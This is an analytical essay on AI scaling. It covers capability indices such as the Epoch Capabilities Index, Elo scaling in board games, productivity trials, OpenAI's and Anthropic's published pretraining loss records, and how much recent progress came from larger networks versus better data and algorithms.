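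A score can also stop rising because of how evaluators run the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let them submit repeated answers. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, scores kept rising well past the usual limit. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A fixed small budget can therefore make successive models look more alike than they are. Part of the gain on some tests came from telling the models whether each answer was right, which a user with an unsolved problem can't do.

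### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around these ceilings by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues describe the method. They assume that each model has a single capability A, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k, and that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − D))).

A computer program then fits A, D and k to all the known scores at once. Models scored on several tests link those tests, so two models' capabilities can be compared even if they were scored on different tests.

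Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have steepness 2. A model with capability 3 would score 98.2% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. A model with capability 4 would score 99.8% and 88%. The easy test barely separates them, but the index puts them a full unit apart because of the hard one. The index can separate the best models only while people keep writing tests that those models partly fail. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

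Ho's team fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula does not include compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise with the logarithm of compute. The team then plotted capability against the logarithm of compute for three families of Meta's Llama models and fitted straight lines, which they had expected. The slopes averaged 0.39 capability units per tenfold increase in compute, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.46, and each family had only four models.

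The published ECI uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's scores for the later Llama families, as of September 2026, show how the index changes with model size when the training recipe stays the same.

| Family | Parameters | ECI | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 115.4 to 125.5 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
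| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 125.5 to 129.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The scores are too uncertain to establish a shortfall from a log-linear trend, although the last row appears to show one. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121, and the intervals for the two larger ones overlap. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion-parameter one.

Compute predicts the index poorly across developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released six months later, with 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 and Grok 4 scored 147.1. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but it would have to be 86 times too high for the two models to have used equal compute.

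### What a steady rise over time implies

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it has risen by about 14 points a year. Both trends are nearly linear.

Log-linear gains produce a straight line over time when compute grows exponentially. If capability is k·ln C plus a constant, and compute grows by a factor g each year, capability rises by k·ln g each year. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Ord cites, Ho's average slope gives 0.23 units a year. Ho and colleagues measured 0.55 at the frontier, so growth in compute probably explains less than half of the trend. Steady yearly progress is compatible with steeply shrinking gains per operation, and it would slow if compute stopped growing exponentially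 and nothing else sped up.

A claim that progress on the index is linear, or that it has doubled in speed, assumes that a point at the top of the scale is worth the same as a point at the bottom. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested a similar scale, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Six of the benchmarks linking older and newer models showed signs that test questions might have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, it cut the measured contribution of rising capability to price changes by about half. An index like this is therefore much more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the gap between them.

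### Board games and the choice of unit

Board games have a better-defined unit. The Elo rating system, which chess players use, sets ratings so that the difference between two players predicts their results. If the ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Unlike a percentage on a fixed test, a rating has no built-in maximum.

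Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, which improves a program by having it play against itself. Between beginner level and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, varied network size in Connect Four and Pentago and found that ratings also rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

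Ratings are themselves logarithms. Each player has a strength γ, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is 400·log₁₀ γ. If a rating rises by c points whenever size grows tenfold, then

γ ∝ N^(c/400),

so a log-linear gain in rating is the same thing as a power law in the odds. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of 0.88, which gives these results against the smallest network:

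| Relative size | Rating advantage | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 352 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 100 | 704 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,056 | 437 to 1 | 99.8% |

With each tenfold increase in parameters, the rating rises by the same amount, the odds rise by more than before and the expected score rises by less. Per added parameter, the odds also rise by slightly less each time, because the exponent of 0.88 is below 1. In Hex, Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in compute imply an exponent of 1.25, so each extra operation improves the odds by more than the last. Whether returns diminish can depend on the unit, as it can for loss, but here both units are in ordinary use.

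Jones offers a simple model that might explain such a law. Each player draws one random number for each unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, which is roughly what Jones observed. The exponent in this model is exactly 1. The model would fit a game in which a network collects strategies in proportion to its compute and the better strategy wins, though Jones says the match with the observed results could be a coincidence.

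The lines eventually flatten because no player can beat perfect play. In Hex, each extra row and column widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 rating points and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Because the game sets the limit, a network that plays perfectly on a small board may still have a lot of room to improve on a larger one.

Ratings sometimes fall before they reach any ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), larger networks played better at Checkers and at Oware, a board game played with seeds, up to a certain size and then got worse. In Oware, networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by reaching perfect play. Many different games converge on the same few endings, so those positions appear unusually often in training. The largest networks became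 better at these unimportant late positions and worse at the early ones that decide games.

The same conversion works for language models. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly in line with their capability measure, with an R² of 0.85. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. Combined with the average Llama slope, this implies that the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.62, or about fourfold for each tenfold increase. That exponent is far above the 0.154 implied by compounding and falling loss alone, but it is still below 1, so each added operation lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. The estimate is rough because one fit comes from Llama models and the other from the models METR tested, which also differed in their training methods.

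### Altman's claims about intelligence and value

Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", so intelligence grows slowly with resources. He nevertheless concludes that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon, because the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

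The first claim has some support. Altman appeals to scaling laws that hold over many orders of magnitude, but the laws shown to hold that widely describe loss, which follows a power law. The evidence that capability rises with the logarithm of compute comes from the fits to model families above, which cover shorter ranges and use scales that researchers constructed.

Altman's argument depends on the third claim, for which *Three Observations* gives no data. Suppose each additional unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources. Value keeps pace with cost only if each unit also multiplies value by ten. If each unit multiplies it by three, value grows exponentially with intelligence but still falls further behind cost at every step. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier keeps rising, so value must eventually overtake cost, but it may take a while. With multipliers of 2, 4, 8, 16,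 32 and 64, value has grown about 33,000-fold after five steps while cost has grown 100,000-fold, and value pulls ahead only at the sixth. Altman's conclusion therefore requires the multipliers to become large enough soon, as well as to keep rising.

### What buyers and workers gain

Prices are one indication of what extra capability is worth. Zhu found that new models usually launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). That is much slower than Altman's tenfold annual fall, but the two figures measure different things. Zhu's estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, while other studies that Zhu cites track the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability and find that the price falls by a factor of five to ten or more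 each year.

Sellers evidently could not charge much more for each step up in capability. Each step may still have been worth a lot to buyers, because competition can hold a price far below what buyers would be willing to pay. Finding out how much it was worth requires measuring what people get done with the models.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how a model's training compute affects productivity in a randomized trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each completed tasks from their profession, such as revising a financial report or analyzing an experiment, with one of 13 language models or with none. Having a model raised base pay per minute by 81% and improved the quality of the work. The differences between models were much smaller. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time a task took by 6.3%. In Merali's earlier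 experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the same increase cut task time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

At those rates, doubling a worker's speed through compute alone would take about 190,000 times the compute for translators and 45 billion times for the other professionals. Such a long extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but it is hard to reconcile with super-exponential value. Even so, small gains can pay for enormous training runs, because a developer trains a model once and millions of people can use it. Suppose ten million workers earning $100,000 a year use a model for all their work. The initial model cost $100 million to train, and each tenfold increase in training cost saves 6.3% of the workers' remaining time.

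| Cost of the new training run | Extra cost | Time saved per year, valued at wages | First-year saving per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.9 billion | $63 billion | $70 |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $59 billion | $6.60 |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | $55 billion | $0.61 |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $52 billion | $0.06 |

The first two steps are a bargain and the third might pay for itself within two years. The fourth would take about 17 years, by which time the model would be long out of date. (The example leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes that compute never gets cheaper.)

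Merali's trial may understate what better models are worth, because it measured people using a chatbot. The quality of the models' own work rose with compute, but the quality of the work people produced with their help did not. Merali suggests that people stopped once the result seemed good enough. The models also had little access to tools, and they helped much less on tasks that required several steps in other software. The value of a model that does a whole job without a person limiting the result could rise much faster with capability than it did in this experiment.

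## What do the loss records of frontier models show?

Most of the evidence relating loss to ability comes from small or older networks, because the leading developers kept the losses of their best models secret. OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in December. The loss of OpenAI's models barely moved between 2023 and late 2025 while its products became far more capable, and then it fell quickly in 2026. Ability can evidently improve a lot without a fall in loss. However, neither record measures the returns to size, because both plot loss against dates and omit parameters and compute.

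### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training text. The figures in the table come from two Chinese news reports, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token.

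| Model | Loss (nats) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These losses are far below the floor of 1.7 or 1.8 nats that researchers estimated from DeepMind's models, but that floor was for general text. Code is much more repetitive than prose, so it is easier to predict.

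Pachocki associates particular abilities with particular losses. In 杨's summary, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason effectively by writing out its steps, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models. Below a loss of 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. At about 0.76, a model began solving one long-open mathematical problem after another, and OpenAI's staff watched the solutions appear in their internal messages. Extrapolating from this, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

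This list is weaker evidence for thresholds than the experiments by Du and colleagues, who kept the training text the same. OpenAI changed its post-training as well as its base models, and Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The list therefore gives some reason to expect new abilities at a lower loss, but little reason to expect them at 0.70 in particular.

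Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how much of the loss is irreducible, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement has been. The next table uses three invented values for the irreducible loss.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-3.5 | Reducible loss, unreleased model | Share removed so far | Share of the rest removed by reaching 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.732 | 26% | 6% |
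| 0.3 | 0.690 | 0.432 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.390 | 0.132 | 66% | 32% |

Reaching 0.69 would be a small further step if the floor is zero, but if the floor is 0.6, it would eliminate almost a third of the loss on this code that any model could still remove.

### A bend in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The ratio is uncertain because few models lie on the steeper line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

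Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The unreleased model is already about halfway there.

Loss improved more slowly during the slow period than a single line suggests. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 was close to GPT-4.5. Steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with scaling up its pretraining runs and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time.

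METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own similar index, although capability scores should also have started rising much faster then if loss largely determined ability. The ECI's pace had roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun that year, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models were responsible for the speedup. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same kind of reasoning training, introduced later.

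OpenAI's ability scores rose faster while its loss was flat, and its loss then fell faster without a matching change in the scores. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026 that Techkoll describes. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model can get better at using those tokens without getting better at predicting any single one, and models can write at length in the tests behind the capability indices. Ability could then have grown through better use of written reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and through lower loss in 2026, while rising at a steady rate overall.

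This explanation requires a coincidence, that progress in one area slowed at about the time it sped up in the other, and METR presents it only as a hypothesis. Part of it has some evidence behind it, since 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. One way to test the rest would be to score all of OpenAI's models with written reasoning switched off. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026, even though the ordinary scores did not.

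### Equal loss and unequal ability

Pachocki published the losses partly to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

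OpenAI's own models show how much that can be. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. OpenAI measured its models' losses before post-training, so the reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason could not have changed them. The near-identical losses suggest that all three models were built on the same base model or very similar ones. In Anthropic's record, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

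GPT-4.5 is the most informative model in the table about the effect of size. It had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so ranking the two by loss alone would have put the weaker model first. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing next to the reasoning models already on sale, but it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained about as much on the published ECI when its size grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, whose loss was close to GPT-4o's, so a 10-point gain is not obviously a shortfall from trend. Reasoning training added more, lifting o1 15.5 points above GPT-4o.

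According to 杨, Pachocki also expects very small falls in loss to bring enormous gains in intelligence as models approach the irreducible level. The same scores allow a rough test of this claim. For every 0.01 nats that loss fell, the index rose by 3.6 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but by only 1.9 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even if all of that later gain is attributed to lower loss and none to better post-training. This is the opposite of the pattern Pachocki expects, but two comparisons are far too few to refute the claim. The models may still be well above the irreducible level, and a point near the top of the index may represent a larger gain in intelligence than one lower down.

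### Anthropic's record

Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses, going back to the first Claude model. 机器之心 lists the values, including three models that Anthropic has not released.

| Model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
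| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Within this family, models with lower loss are mostly more capable. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points in three months as their loss fell by 0.013. But the relation is loose. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and the first unreleased model scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 with nearly the same loss.

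Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, which does not mean that its models predict text better. The companies used different text, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits each word into many more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. The index scores show how misleading a direct comparison would be. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are only three points apart, with losses of 0.761 and 0.237. (The index comparison isn't perfectly even either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public.)

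Percentage changes are somewhat easier to compare, since a tokenizer that makes every loss a third smaller doesn't affect them. Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 8% a year from then to Opus 5.5. OpenAI's fell by roughly 2% a year before the bend and nearly 20% a year after it. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, and it attributes part of the difference to how flat OpenAI's curve was before. Much of OpenAI's unusual improvement in 2026 may therefore be catching up after a slow period. The percentages still depend on the choice of text, so they can't establish which company improved more.

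### How much does ability rise at a fixed loss?

The comparisons so far involve a few models at a time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used a larger group to estimate how much ability grows when loss stays the same. The group consisted of 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with base models that were available too. They had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

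ECI = a − b·L + c·t,

where L is the corrected loss, t is the release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in ECI scores.

The estimate of the constant c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have equally good base models and one was released 18 months after the other, the formula predicts that the newer one will score about 10 points higher. Over the same period, the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

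The 90% figure includes the contribution of the release date, so it is not the share of ability that loss alone explains. The date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better post-training data. The other half of progress doesn't isolate the benefit of size either, because a base model can reach a lower loss through better text or a better design as well as more parameters.

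Newer models usually have lower losses, so nineteen models is a small sample for separating the effect of age from that of loss. The wide range of sizes helps, because it supplies models of the same age with very different losses. Ivanov also tried several variations of the analysis. Restricting it to one developer's models could change the estimate noticeably, but 52% stayed within the margin of error every time. One large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is missing because it did not fit on Ivanov's machine.

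Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's history suggests that it can be too low. GPT-4o and o3 came out about eleven months apart with almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index, roughly three times Ivanov's annual rate. Every model in Ivanov's sample already had reasoning training, so the regression misses the one-time gain from introducing it and measures only the slower improvement that followed.

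### Is the bend in OpenAI's curve real?

A change in tokenizer may have distorted the early part of the curve. OpenAI moved from cl100k to the larger o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, so each token carries more of the total loss. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 on GPT-4's tokenizer. OpenAI's progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the later rate would be very roughly four times the earlier one instead of seven. But the correction could not account for the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in between.

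Toby Ord raised a broader worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. A small sample makes the level of the loss uncertain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because they all predicted the same code and an unusually difficult file would raise every model's loss. The sample would produce a false bend only if it favored the 2026 models in particular.

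Code-heavy training is one possible explanation, which Ord also suggested. Developers have put more emphasis on programming in recent models, so loss on code might fall quickly while loss on other text falls slowly. Lourie, Hu and Cho probably saw a small version of this effect when they compared training texts.

Ivanov checked whether this matters among open-weight models by measuring their loss on separate mixtures of web pages, code and miscellaneous writing. Each mixture combined three datasets, all more recent than anything the models had trained on. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the figure of 6.9 points a year. This is fairly good evidence that a code sample can stand in for text in general, but it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's curve, since OpenAI may have changed its training text in 2026 more sharply than the open-weight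 developers did. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

Developers can also change a model's measured loss without changing how useful the finished product is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include lowering the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and testing a model on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, however capable it is in other ways. Small differences between neighboring models on either company's curve may therefore mean very little, but a fall of 0.14 nats across several OpenAI models is harder to dismiss.

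### A curve over time and a curve over size

Raschka takes OpenAI's record as evidence that pretraining is not leveling off, and the losses support that conclusion. A model has reached 0.732 on this code, so the irreducible loss cannot be much higher than that, unless the code overlaps with the model's training text. OpenAI's models fell far below 0.9 within a year of the end of 2025, though three years of losses near 0.9 had made it reasonable to suspect that the floor was close to that level. A flat stretch in loss over time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that no improvement is left, since the developer may have stopped improving its base models for a while.

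Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which a test of the scaling law requires. The fall from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the missing compute figures matter. If the published Chinchilla exponents applied to OpenAI's code and only compute changed, that fall would require the following increases.

| Assumed floor | Fall in reducible loss | Compute needed |
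|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 23% | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 47% | about 60 times |

The exponents come from different text, so these numbers are only illustrative. If OpenAI used 20 times the compute, it did worse than the scaling law predicts under the first two floors and better under the third. Even if the compute figures were known, the comparison wouldn't show how much of the fall in loss came from more parameters and how much from more or better text.

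## How much of recent progress came from making networks larger?

Larger networks probably account for less than half of the progress in language models since GPT-4. In that time, developers also found better training text and methods, and ways to make models reason at length before answering. A graph of capability against release date shows the combined effect of all these changes. Separating the causes is difficult, partly because some methods work well only in large networks.

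### Counting everything as compute

The usual approach converts each improvement into compute. If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt at this, observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. The logarithms of the gains therefore add, so researchers can assign each cause a percentage share of the total.

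*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used results from 230 models to estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute in training runs grew about ten million times. More recently, Ho and colleagues estimated from their benchmark scale that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The next table compares that with the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Ord cites.

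| Period | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Compute's share | Parameters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2023 | 10 million times | 22,000 times | 62% | 31% |
| Recent years, per year | 4 times | 6 times | 44% | 22% |

In the last column, parameters get half of compute's share, assuming developers split extra compute evenly between parameters and text, as DeepMind advised.

These shares are rough. "Efficiency" means whatever compute doesn't explain, and in the second row that includes post-training as well as better text and network designs. The second row fits the other measurements by Ho's team. At the average Llama slope, 24 times the effective compute would add 0.54 capability units a year, and they measured 0.55. But both numbers come from the same scale, so the match is weak confirmation. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a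 guess that algorithms contribute 60% or 80% of AI progress, which would leave even less for size.

### Better text or better recipes?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held compute fixed and varied the training recipe and the text. They took a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained networks using combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the text that most improves a model.

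Because the training text varied, Patel and Han could not fairly compare losses, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in text raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the improvement in recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variance in scores.

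If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years without any increase in compute, or 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. Reasoning training explains some of the difference, because Patel and Han studied only pretraining. The small scale of the experiment may explain more. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters, and GPT-4 used two million times as much compute.

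Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split between text and recipes holds for large models. A large network can learn from a mixture of good and bad text, while a small one has little capacity to spare for the bad. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large network would have to train on the same passages dozens of times. Recipes may matter more at large scale, because much of the research behind them aimed to keep big training runs from failing or running out of memory. An invention that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may not improve a run of 10¹⁹ at all.

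### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the value of a method changes with compute. Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. If the reducible loss follows a power law under both methods, with exponents κ_old and κ_new, then

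f(C) ∝ C^(1 − κ_old/κ_new).

A new method is called scale-dependent if its exponent is larger than the old method's, because its gain then grows with compute. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale.

Gundlach's team first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer. Most had cut the compute needed by less than half. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, all the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

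The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the transformers' loss fell faster with compute. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the other kind at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. The next table shows the results extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the team's figure for compute budgets in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
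|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Both of the large gains depend on scale. The second concerns network size directly, because following Kaplan's rule made networks too large for the amount of training text, and this wasted more compute as training compute grew.

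Ord claimed that better algorithms leave the scaling exponent unchanged. In these results, that was true of the changes to transformers since 2017 that Gundlach's team tested, but not of the transformer itself. The Baidu team had found no effect of design on the exponent, but it compared only older designs. The extrapolation is the weak point, because none of the networks had more than 29 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach's team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, but better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed that gap further.

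When a method's benefit depends on scale, credit for progress can't always be divided between size and method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A developer who goes from the old method at the smaller scale to the new method at the larger scale increases effective compute 400,000-fold.

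| Order of the changes | Credit to the method | Credit to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Method first, then scale | 1.1 times | about 364,000 times |
| Scale first, then method | 4 times | 100,000 times |

The result is the same either way, and nothing about it favors one order over the other.

The ambiguity is smaller over short periods. In another of Davidson's invented examples, compute triples in a year, and that year's new methods improve efficiency 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so scale dependence would distort their figures only slightly. Over a decade the distortion can be huge, and the choice of baseline also matters. Gundlach's team calculated that one series of ever-larger modern networks gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

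### How much compute did recent models use?

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. According to 机器之心, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far fewer operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

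GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so 10²⁶ is five times as much. At the average Llama slope, five times the compute would close about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was more capable than GPT-5. So most of the improvement in those models must have come from something other than additional training compute, unless Claude models gain far more from compute than Llama models did.

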